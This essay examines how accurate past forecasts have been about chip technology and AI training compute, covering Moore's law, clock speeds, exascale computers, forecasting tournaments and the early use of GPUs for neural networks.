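Chipmakers know more about their own factories than anyone else, but even their three-year plans can go badly wrong. Ungerer and colleagues collected several chipmakers' plans in 2017. TSMC planned "5 nm" production for 2020 and met that date. Intel planned "7 nm" for early to mid-2020 and was about three and a half years late. GlobalFoundries planned to mass-produce "7 nm" chips in the second half of 2018, then abandoned the process that August.

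Roadmap forecasts also depend on assumptions about how designers will use their transistors. An edition from 2000 predicted that fast on-chip memory would fill 94% of a chip by 2014. The forecast failed because designers found many other uses for the space, not because of any problem in manufacturing.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The clearest failure concerned clock speed. By Semiconductor Engineering's account, processor speeds doubled nearly every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 2.4 gigahertz when Gelsinger made his forecast in April 2002, and eight more years of such growth would have taken it to almost 100. His figure of 30 gigahertz therefore already assumed a slowdown, to a doubling every 2.2 years. (The article says that extrapolation gives about 10 gigahertz for 2010, which doesn't fit its own doubling time.)

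The roadmap's consensus was more cautious. Markov reports that it initially predicted 10-gigahertz processors for the "45 nm" generation. Intel began selling "45 nm" processors in late 2007, and chips of that generation ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Intel had already released a 3.8-gigahertz server chip in November 2004, and ten years later no standard commercial processor ran at twice that clock speed.

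The cause was leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and Dennard scaling requires that threshold to shrink as the transistor does. But heat always gives some electrons enough energy to cross a transistor that is off, and the number that cross grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies leakage by ten at most. Cutting a threshold of 0.4 volts by 30%, as one generation of Dennard scaling requires, lowers it by 120 millivolts and multiplies leakage by up to 100, though by less in real transistors. Electrons tunneling through the thinner insulation add to the leakage.

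Exponential growth of this kind is hard to notice early. Suppose leakage accounts for 0.1% of a chip's power and grows 30-fold per generation. After one generation it is still only about 3% of the original power, but after two it is almost as large as everything else combined. In practice, designers slowed the decline in threshold voltages before leakage grew that large. Semiconductor Engineering says that leakage had become very apparent by 65 nm, the generation before the one in the roadmap's forecast.

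The supply voltage has to exceed the threshold by a safety margin, so when thresholds stopped falling, supply voltages did too. If a chipmaker then shrinks transistors by a factor κ at constant voltage:

- κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area;
- each has 1/κ of the electrical capacitance, so each switch takes 1/κ of the energy;
- if the clock also runs κ times as fast, the heat per unit area rises by κ² × (1/κ) × κ = κ²;
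- if the clock speed stays the same, the heat still rises by κ.

Under Dennard scaling, a chip's heat stayed constant from one generation to the next. With a typical scaling factor κ of 1.4 and a fixed voltage, heat doubles in each generation if the clock speeds up and rises by 40% if the clock speed stays the same. Chips were already hard to cool, so makers held clock speeds down and used the extra transistors for more cores.

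Forecasts about cores then failed as well. Doug Burger, a chip designer at Microsoft, told Cross that the consensus had been that everything would be fine if the industry could reach 1,000 cores on a chip. But programs were very hard to divide into so many parts, and most desktop chips in 2016 had between 4 and 16 cores. Markov describes another prediction, that heat would soon force designers to leave 99% of a chip switched off at any moment. By the simple rule above, the usable share falls by a factor of 1.4 per generation at constant clock speed, so it would take almost 14 generations to reach 1%.

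At least one person inside Intel had warned about the heat three years before Gelsinger's forecast. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed the company's microprocessor research, showed a conference a graph of the heat produced per unit area by successive processors. For comparison, he marked the levels for a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun.

Pollack's graph showed that something had to change, but not what. Engineers might have improved cooling or made transistors that leaked less, and someone who expected them to succeed could still reasonably have forecast 10 gigahertz. The graph is also famous because its warning proved correct, and few people remember warnings about problems that engineers later solved. Even so, recognizing this failure did not require hindsight, because the relevant physics was known and a senior engineer had presented the trend in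 public.

### Predicted ends of Moore's law

Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked to Cross that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. One way to test their predictions is to say the law has ended when the number of transistors on the largest chips takes more than three years to double, averaged over most of a decade. Between Intel's 5-billion-transistor chip of 2014 and Nvidia's 76-billion-transistor RTX 4090 of 2022, the count doubled about every two years. That comparison switches from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, which makes growth look faster. Nvidia's largest chip in 2013 had about 7 billion transistors, so among graphics chips alone the doubling time was about 2.6 years. On either comparison, the law had not ended by 2022.

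A stricter definition, that Moore's law ends when the leading manufacturer can no longer shrink its transistors every two years, puts the end much earlier, in 2014. Intel used to keep that pace, but Cross reports that Intel's "14 nm" chips reached the market that year nearly a year behind schedule, and that the next generation was late too.

Moore himself made several predictions about when Moore's law would end. In 2005 he saw no end in sight, but added that he could see only a decade or so ahead. Fox News' *Moore's Law Won't Last Forever, Says Moore* reports that at an Intel event in 2007 he expected the law to expire in 10 to 15 years. When Courtland (2015) suggested in *The Law That’s Not a Law* that he had predicted the end several times, Moore replied that he had "never quite predicted the end of it". He said he could never see past the next couple of chip generations, and the apparent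 limits kept moving further away. He then said that he saw the law dying in the next decade or so.

Others gave similar dates. Scientific American's *Moore's Law* (2012) says that even optimists saw possible trouble about a decade away. Markoff (2015) reports that technologists feared a reckoning by the mid-2020s, and *Moore’s Law Running Out of Room, Tech Looks for a Successor* (2016) puts the limit about five years away. A Slashdot headline (2016) relays the roadmap's prediction that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021.

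| Who expected the end | Made | Predicted end | If it ends with a three-year doubling time | If it ended in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | 2007 | 2017–2022 | Up to 5 years too early, or more | 3 to 8 years too late |
| Optimists in Scientific American | 2012 | About 2022 | Too early, if only slightly | 8 years too late |
| Moore | 2015 | About 2025 | Undecided | 11 years too late |
| Technologists in Markoff | 2015 | About 2025 | Undecided | 11 years too late |
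| *Moore’s Law Running Out of Room* | 2016 | About 2021 | At least 1 year too early | 7 years too late |
| Roadmap, as relayed by Slashdot | 2016 | 2021 | At least 1 year too early | 7 years too late |

The same predictions are too early under one definition and too late under the other, and a definition based on cost would give a third result. Markoff wrote in 2015 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling, and the analyst Linley Gwennap told Cross that "from an economic standpoint, Moore's law is over". Intel's Mark Bohr rejected such talk as a "misimpression" (Blumenthal, 2017, *Alumnus speaks out for Intel*).

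Between 2007 and 2016, the predicted end stayed between 2017 and 2025. It would have moved nine years later if, as Bohr joked, the end were always ten years away. Six predictions are too few to establish a pattern, and their sources probably talked to the same engineers. But they suggest that by about 2007 experts had a specific obstacle in mind, the size of atoms, and were not just repeating a habitual worry. The experts foresaw a period of difficulty fairly well, but not exactly what would stop.

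Earlier warnings about particular techniques were much less accurate. Someone announced the end of optical lithography in 1977, and others did so in 1986, but the industry was still using it in 2014.

### Exascale computers and the forecast for 2047

An exascale computer performs at least 10¹⁸ floating-point operations a second. In 2008, a group led by the computer scientist Peter Kogge studied for DARPA, the US military's research agency, whether anyone could build one by 2015 that used only about 20 megawatts. The group found no technology in sight that would do it. In 2022, seven years after the study's target date, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first exascale machine in the public rankings, performing 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on about 21 megawatts.

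The study was right because the target required an abrupt change in the trend. The fastest computer of 2008, Roadrunner, performed about 0.44 billion operations per joule. One exaflop on 20 megawatts requires 50 billion, a 114-fold improvement, so efficiency would have had to double every year until 2015. Efficiency instead improved about 120-fold in 14 years, doubling every two years. Anyone who assumed that rate in 2008 would have predicted 2022 almost exactly, but the right rate is easier to pick afterward.

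By 2017 the forecasts had become funded plans. Ungerer and colleagues report that the US government expected at least one exascale system in 2021 or 2022, using 20 to 30 megawatts. Frontier met both conditions. China planned to have Tianhe-3 fully operational by 2020, but China has never submitted an exascale machine to the public rankings, so outsiders can't check that plan in the same way.

Bell and Gray thought it safe to predict that computers in 2047 would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997. If power kept growing by 60% a year, they would be 10 billion times as powerful. At constant rates, computers in 2026 would be about 800 times as powerful as those of 1997 under the minimum prediction, and about 830,000 times as powerful under the 60% trend.

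In Bell and Gray's cautious case, however, the growth rate falls after 2010 rather than staying constant. A footnote takes 450-fold growth by 2010 from the 1994 roadmap, which leaves only 16% a year for the remaining 37 years. On that path, growth by 2026 would be about 4,700-fold.

Which case is nearer depends on the kind of computer, which they didn't specify. For an ordinary processor, The Economist's *The future of computing* says that a Skylake chip had about 400,000 times the computing power of Intel's first microprocessor, made 44 years earlier. That is growth of 34% a year, or about 4,900-fold over the 29 years from 1997 to 2026, which is close to the cautious path. This estimate may be too high, because the average includes the years when clock speeds were still rising quickly.

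Supercomputers have improved faster than even the trend case predicts. The fastest machine in mid-1997, ASCI Red, ran at about 1.07 teraflops on a standard benchmark. Frontier was roughly a million times as fast 25 years later, while the trend case implies a 127,000-fold increase. Much of the difference came from building larger machines, since Frontier uses about 25 times as much power. Performance per watt rose about 41,000-fold, which is still much closer to the trend case than to the cautious case.

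Bell and Gray wrote that Bell's past forecasts had usually been too conservative about hardware and too optimistic about software. Their hardware example is the 1975 price forecast in the table above, which implied that prices would halve about every three years. They say the forecast was accurate, but that Bell failed to foresee mass production and annual sales of 100 million personal computers. Bell chose this example himself 22 years later, so it is weaker evidence than a full list of his forecasts would be.

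### Do roadmaps make themselves come true?

Chipmakers used Moore's law as a schedule, so its success may reflect coordination more than foresight. Moore told Courtland that his law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry" instead of just recording its progress. The Chip Letter explains that a public timetable can let equipment makers, chipmakers and customers know when to be ready for the next generation, so that none has to wait for the others.

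Coordination can't be the whole explanation, because the industry also had a roadmap for 10-gigahertz processors and 64-gigabit memory chips, and neither arrived on time. Coordination can get the right machines into a factory by a given date, but it can't change how leakage depends on voltage. A roadmap can therefore be self-fulfilling only if planners choose a rate that physics and budgets allow, which takes some foresight. The Chip Letter adds that too slow a schedule would also have failed, because the new chips would not have attracted enough buyers to pay for the next generation.

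The early record also doesn't fit the objection. Moore later said he didn't think anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast, yet its rate was right. Competition seems to have maintained the pace before roadmaps did. Around 1980, American companies tried to get ahead on 64-kilobit memory chips by using techniques meant for the following generation, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. So a company could lose by trying to move faster than the usual pace as well as by moving slower. Many of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's back-test also improved at fairly steady rates, and few had anything like the chip industry's roadmap.

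People who only want to know how fast chips will improve can ignore why a roadmap is accurate until the coordination behind it weakens. That coordination may have begun to weaken in 2016. *Moore's Law Running Out of Room* describes a global alliance of chipmakers backing away from its reliance on Moore's law, and Nature's *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016) says that the industry would soon stop pursuing it. By 2017 only four companies could still make the most advanced chips, and GlobalFoundries dropped out a year later. With so few companies left, an industry forecast depends heavily on whether each of them can carry out its own plans.

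### Experts against statistical models

Few studies directly compare chip experts with statistical models. The best recent one, *Human Vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024), concerns sales, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to technical progress. It compares forecasts from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), whose industry experts meet twice a year to predict sales in each product category, with those from nine statistical and machine-learning methods. The comparison covers 110 categories from January 2018 to August 2023, and the models used only each category's past sales.

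When the models had data only up to the end of the previous quarter, the experts' forecasts were more accurate. The models' best average squared error was 33% higher than the experts', and their best average percentage error was 9% higher. But the experts met in the middle of the quarter they were forecasting, when they probably already knew their own companies' sales for its first month. When Steinmeister and Pauly gave the models that month's data too, the models' best squared error was 36% lower than the experts', and their best percentage error was 39% lower.

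Some of that improvement is automatic, because a model that already has data for one month in three has less left to predict. Steinmeister and Pauly estimate that this alone should cut the squared error by about a third, but the best model's squared error fell by about half. The experts' advantage in the first comparison may therefore have come mostly from fresher information rather than better judgment. The test includes only 11 expert forecasts per category, from a period that covers the pandemic and a severe chip shortage.

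Steinmeister and Pauly found that the experts had no advantage in newer product categories, where models have less history to learn from. However, even the shortest series in their data covered more than seven years of monthly data. Forecasters of a new kind of chip often have no sales history and need to look years ahead instead of three months.

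## Forecasts of the compute available for AI

Forecasts of the compute available for artificial intelligence (AI), like the sales forecasts Steinmeister and Pauly tested, depend on customers' budgets as well as on engineering. Most of them concern training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to teach a model from data. A few large companies decide how much to spend on training, and they can raise their budgets much faster than chipmakers can improve chips.

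### Spending and chips

The compute of a training run is a product of three factors:

training compute = spending × price-performance × utilization.

Price-performance here is the number of operations a dollar buys at the chips' top speed, and utilization is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Spending should include only the hardware the run occupies. If a company owns $10 billion of chips that last four years, and a run takes half of them for three months, the run costs $10 billion × 1/2 × 1/16, or about $310 million.

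OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) uses a version without prices, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the utilization. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, trained for about 5.5 days on two graphics cards that could each do 1.58 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilization of 33%, that comes to 0.0058 petaFLOPS-days. (One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Counting AlexNet's operations directly gave a similar figure, 0.0054 petaFLOPS-days.

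Growth in training compute is the product of growth in spending and growth in chip performance per dollar. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organization Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Together these imply 5.2-fold yearly growth, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch finds in the training compute of leading language models since 2020. The match is partly luck, since the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023. On these numbers, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

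Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had predicted this improvement in chips perfectly but assumed that budgets would stay the same. She would have expected compute to grow 7.3-fold in five years (1.49⁵). Compute actually grew about 3,100-fold (5⁵), so her forecast would have been over 400 times too low. A second forecaster who predicted spending correctly but assumed that chips would stop improving would have expected a 525-fold increase, and her forecast would have been only six times too low.

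Real forecasts are hard to score this precisely because developers generally don't publish the compute of their largest recent runs. *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, closed to new predictions in March 2025 without an answer. The forecast on a related Metaculus question, about the highest estimated compute of any run, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another way to estimate the largest run is to take the compute of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI trained in 2020 with 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, and multiply it by five each year. This gives 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025, which is probably too high because GPT-3 was one of the largest models of its time. A reasonable guess for the largest run by the end of 2025 is therefore between 5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and about a fifth of that a year earlier.

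### The 3.4-month trend

In 2018 OpenAI estimated the compute behind well-known AI results since 2012 and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI did not predict a value for any later year, but it thought the trend could last several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon.

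OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually stop the trend, but noted that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so absolute limits were "far away". The largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars. If chips didn't get cheaper, doubling every 3.4 months would take spending from $5 million to $1 trillion in only five years, or 17.6 doublings.

The trend stopped holding almost as soon as OpenAI published it. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. Extended to the end of 2025, the trend gives about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 700 to 3,000 times too high.

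One reason for the error is that the trend ended on an unusually large system. AlphaGo Zero used about 20 times as much compute as OpenAI estimated for a big translation system from the year before. If it had used a tenth as much, a line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would have had a doubling time of 4.2 months instead of 3.4. Over eight years, that difference alone changes the forecast about 40-fold. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) notes that a later analysis with more data found a doubling time of around six months.

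### When the trend would become unaffordable

Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that such fast growth would soon cost too much. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put dates on the argument. They priced a petaFLOPS-day at about $450, the cost of renting Google's AI chips and running them at full speed. By the end of 2021 the trend called for a run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million. After that, the cost of the largest run would pass

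- the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023;
- the yearly cost of the Apollo program, as a share of today's economy, in October 2024;
- the entire US gross domestic product (GDP) in June 2026.

Cheaper chips would delay the last date only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. The supply of chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. By the end of 2025, a single training run that kept to the trend would need every chip in data centers for three years. Even if their estimate of the number of chips was off by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a year.

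Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend in AI compute would break within two or three years, if it had not already. They were right, but this was a fairly safe prediction because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied. They expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and didn't give a rate. They thought future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to invest in researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power. Compute then grew about fivefold a year, which is still two-thirds of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who took "slowdown" to mean that compute would stop being the main driver of progress was misled.

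Lohn and Musser's caution was understandable given the evidence they had. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 did only 5% more standard-precision operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017, although less precise arithmetic let newer chips train models two to three times faster. *Summary of Scaling AI*, published later by their institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported signs that demand for the largest models was slowing.

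Their argument also applies to the current trend, but it gives a later date. If the cost of a run starts at $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, it reaches $30 trillion, about a year of US output, in a little over eight years.

### Cotra's two forecasts for 2025

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published a report on when developers could afford enough compute to train an AI that would transform the economy. She assumed that by 2025 the largest training run would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Together these assumptions imply a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is at most about five times too low and may be almost exactly right.

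The total was close because two errors partly canceled out. In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of compute per dollar in 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, an increase of 9.5-fold. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar give her three reasons:

- she had used the V100 as her reference chip, and the A100 was two to three times as powerful;
- big companies paid two to three times less than the rental prices she had used;
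- utilization had improved from about a third to about a half, a factor of 1.5.

These corrections multiply to between 6-fold and 13.5-fold, which accounts for the whole revision. They mostly correct her starting point and have little to do with how fast chips would improve. Even the revised figure was too low by 2023, judging by Epoch's estimate at the time. At 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the largest run of 2025 would have cost at most about $600 million, so her $1 billion was probably too high.

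Correcting the price-performance error but keeping the old budget makes the forecast for 2025 less accurate, raising it to 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is two to eight times too high. Cotra did say in 2022 that a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become less likely, because technology companies had lost much of their market value. Still, an accurate forecast of total compute isn't evidence that the forecaster was right about either chips or budgets.

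### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 experts on topics related to existential risk and 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. One question was about how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and another was about the lowest price of computing power from a widely used processor.

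*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) gives median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. If so, the superforecasters' figure was already too low when the tournament closed that October, more than two years before the forecast date. The forecasters couldn't easily have known this, because GPT-4 had not been released and outsiders didn't know how much OpenAI was spending.

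The longer forecasts were even more cautious. The superforecasters' 90% range for growth in spending between 2024 and 2050 was 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%. From 2009 to 2022, spending on the largest runs had roughly tripled every year. Budgets can't triple every year for decades, so a 26-year average should be far lower. But even 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, would take 26 years to multiply spending by 15, an increase that takes about 26 months at Epoch's current rate.

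Forecasters who gave low numbers mostly multiplied current costs by a modest factor. They argued that training costs had been stable at about $10 million for a few years, that big companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of data would keep language models small. Those who gave high numbers started from company budgets or the costs of past megaprojects and assumed that spending would rise quickly to those levels.

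The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 implied 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90% range from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already outside that range. Part of the gap comes from the question, which specified retail prices at a chip's release and so excluded the discounts that big companies get. But some forecasters also relied on outdated figures and unknowingly predicted that future prices would be higher than current ones. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives little weight to the tournament's longer-range hardware forecasts because those for 2024 and 2030 already looked so wrong.

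The table compares the forecasts that imply a specific amount of compute. The estimates of the real values are rough, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Forecast | Spending × FLOP per dollar | Implied largest run | Compared with the likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended to the end of 2025 | Not split | 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 700 to 3,000 times too high |
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | $1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Up to 5 times too low |
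| Cotra's 2022 price-performance with her 2020 budget, for 2025 | $1 billion × 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 to 8 times too high |
| Superforecasters in 2022, for 2024 | $35 million × 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 to 18 times too low |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on spending, but this is weak evidence that expertise helped. Only 14 to 21 experts answered each question on AI inputs, and at most seven of them specialized in AI.

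The tournament's published scores cover 38 of its 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

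Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports AI results for test scores but gives no separate score for the compute questions. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too pessimistic about AI, and their low compute forecasts fit that pattern. This does not show that they are too cautious about everything, since both groups were too optimistic about climate technology.

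### Questions on Metaculus

An earlier Metaculus forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) asked whether a training run would reach 6.02 × 10²³ operations by the end of 2019. The 68 forecasters gave this a 70% chance, and it didn't happen. Their Brier score was 0.49, worse than if they had said 50%.

Avogadro's number of operations is about 7,000 petaFLOPS-days, almost exactly where OpenAI's trend line would have been at the end of 2019, so the forecast was reasonable for anyone who expected the trend to continue. GPT-3 used only about half as many operations the following year. This miss suggests the forecasters may have relied heavily on a trend that had already broken, though a single miss can't show that they were badly calibrated.

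In 2024, 32 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 90% chance that the US government would deem some model to have been trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP before 2026 (*Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained*, 2024). Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the same day the new administration revoked the executive order that had made 10²⁶ FLOP a reporting threshold. A compute forecast can become impossible to score if it depends on an institution that stops measuring compute.

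These questions are too few to show whether Metaculus has a consistent bias. Open Philanthropy's (2023) review of Metaculus forecasts about AI mentions an earlier analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. A year or two later, the tournament's forecasters predicted slower progress than occurred. Those who remembered the end of the 3.4-month trend may have overcorrected, but nobody has tested this.

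### How fast compute is growing now

Epoch AI finds that training compute grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success led to a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips.

The two rates can't both continue for long. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the share of new chips needed for a run of fixed length doubles every year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years. Longer runs can delay this, but eventually training compute has to grow more slowly or chip production has to grow faster.

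Epoch's dashboard doesn't give error ranges for these rates. In 2018, OpenAI aimed to estimate each run's compute to within a factor of two or three, and it could use published papers and often check its figures with their authors. For the closed models of 2026, outsiders have to infer compute from incomplete evidence, such as the size of a developer's data centers, so their errors may be larger. A threefold error at one end of a six-year trend could make fivefold annual growth look like anything from 4.2-fold to 6-fold.

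An average over several years also hides recent changes. If training compute grew fivefold a year for five years and then 2.5-fold in the sixth, the six-year average would still be 4.5-fold a year. With errors this large, nobody could tell from the average that growth had halved. Growth in training compute may therefore already have slowed to match growth in chip sales without a noticeable change in the average.

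Developers may also keep their most expensive models private, so an estimate based on released models could miss the largest training run. Cotra guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased run had used two to eight times as much compute as the largest public one.

### Forecasts still open

Epoch expects current trends in training compute and cost to continue through 2030. Data centers already under construction will supply some of this growth. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as about 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The Metaculus forecast for all AI compute at the start of 2028 is equivalent to 65 million H100s, with a range from 34 to 108 million, but only three people have contributed to it.

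Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, describes a sharp slowdown after 2028. He estimates that the compute of the largest training systems will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from larger budgets, and he doubts that companies can keep raising them. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until around 2050.

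He later allowed for the cost of the largest system to rise from $140 billion in the late 2020s to $840 billion, which moved the date to about 2045. Growth would then average roughly 1.55-fold a year. He expects a painful contraction in the early 2030s, followed by a recovery.

A critic replied that the slowdown could be even worse. Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, so if spending on AI chips stopped growing, price-performance would probably improve more slowly too. Nesov answered that new chip technology takes many years to develop, so research paid for by the current boom may still produce better chips in the 2030s.

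Data might show by the end of 2030 whether he is right. After two years, compute would have grown 12-fold at 3.5-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold at 1.55-fold a year. This fivefold difference is larger than the likely error in each estimate. Single training systems that cost much more than $140 billion in the early 2030s would also count against him. If compute kept growing quickly because chips suddenly became much cheaper, he would be wrong about price-performance but could still be right about budgets.

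Nesov's scenario applies only if newer training methods disappoint and no other breakthrough transforms AI, and he says he does not particularly expect these conditions to hold. If AI became profitable enough to pay for ever-larger systems, fast growth would mean that his conditions had not been met, but it would not refute his reasoning. The forecast would be fully testable only if he said in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

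## Case histories of expected and unexpected advances

Forecasting tournaments score only the questions that someone thought to ask. Histories of particular technologies can include developments that no tournament asked about and explain why an advance came late or from an unexpected direction. Their weakness is that writers choose which technologies to describe after learning how things turned out.

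### Why remembered breakthroughs make a biased sample

Suppose engineers announce 100 breakthroughs and 10 of them arrive. If later writers mention nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the failures, they will describe 9 successes and 9 failures. A reader who counts the cases will conclude that half of all announced breakthroughs arrive, when the true figure is a tenth. In general,

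odds of success among remembered cases = true odds × (chance of remembering a success ÷ chance of remembering a failure).

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio in brackets is 9, so the remembered odds are even. The ratio for real hardware is unknown, and it might be below one for some kinds of forecast, since people retell a spectacular miss like Gelsinger's 30 gigahertz prediction more often than a dull success.

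It also matters which rate a reader wants to know. Every possible advance falls into one of four groups:

| | Arrived | Did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody forecast it | A | B |
| Nobody forecast it | C | D |

The hit rate, A/(A + B), is the share of forecasts that come true, which is what an investor needs to know after hearing an announcement. Sceptics who say that leaps come out of nowhere are talking about A/(A + C), the share of advances that somebody forecast. The two can differ enormously. If engineers announce enough breakthroughs, they may foresee every real one even though 95% of their forecasts are wrong.

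A historian needs a document from before the outcome to put a case in the top row. A product launch or a published factory plan is enough, since it shows that a company bet money on a result. It is harder to show that a case belongs in the bottom row, because a single forgotten paper can rule it out, which is roughly what happens with graphics chips.

### How graphics chips came to train neural networks

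A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. Training consists mostly of multiplying grids of numbers (matrices), and each multiplication splits into many small, independent sums. An ordinary processor, or CPU, handles varied instructions a few at a time. A GPU is designed to compute the colors of many pixels at once, so it suits matrix multiplication much better.

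Some researchers knew early on that neural networks needed massively parallel hardware, and *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites essays from the 1980s that argued this. But nobody could use a graphics card for neural networks until manufacturers let programmers write their own pixel shaders, the small programs that determine a pixel's color.

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, describe how to use them. This is a Microsoft patent application that claims priority from a filing of December 2003, almost nine years before the result that made the method famous. The trick was to disguise a neural network as a picture:

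1. The programmer stores the weights in the card's memory as if they were an image.
2. A pixel shader calculates each new number as if it were a color. No pixel can affect another, so the card is free to calculate as many as it can at the same time.
3. A network also has to add up long lists of products, which pixels that can't communicate are unable to do in one go. The card therefore multiplies in one pass and adds the results in several more.
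4. The weights stay on the card throughout, because the connection back to the CPU is slow.

The patent application says that uses such as speech and handwriting recognition had attracted "relatively little interest" from people programming GPUs. This is evidence from the time that few others were working on the idea, although patent applicants have a reason to stress how new their ideas are.

*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2005 conference paper by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, reported modest gains from using graphics cards to train a small neural network to read handwritten digits. An Nvidia card was up to 3.3 times as fast as their ordinary program on a Pentium 4. But Intel's optimized software made the same Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the card's advantage to 1.5-fold, and on the smallest network the card was slower. A card from ATI ran up to seven times as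 fast, but it rounded numbers too coarsely and made about twice as many errors. Given these results, an engineer in 2005 could reasonably have ignored the paper.

The paper's forecast was better than its results. Steinkraus and colleagues predicted that the speedup would grow with each GPU generation, because GPUs were improving faster than CPUs and their makers had a strong incentive to make them more general. Geer (2005) likewise reported in *Taking the graphics processor beyond graphics* that GPU performance had risen faster than Moore's law for several years, and attributed this to the demand for more complex visual effects in games.

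In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a tool that let programmers write general calculations for its GPUs without expressing them as graphics operations. Buck had joined the company by then and helped create CUDA. With CUDA, a programmer divides a job into blocks, and each block into threads that run side by side and share a small, fast memory.

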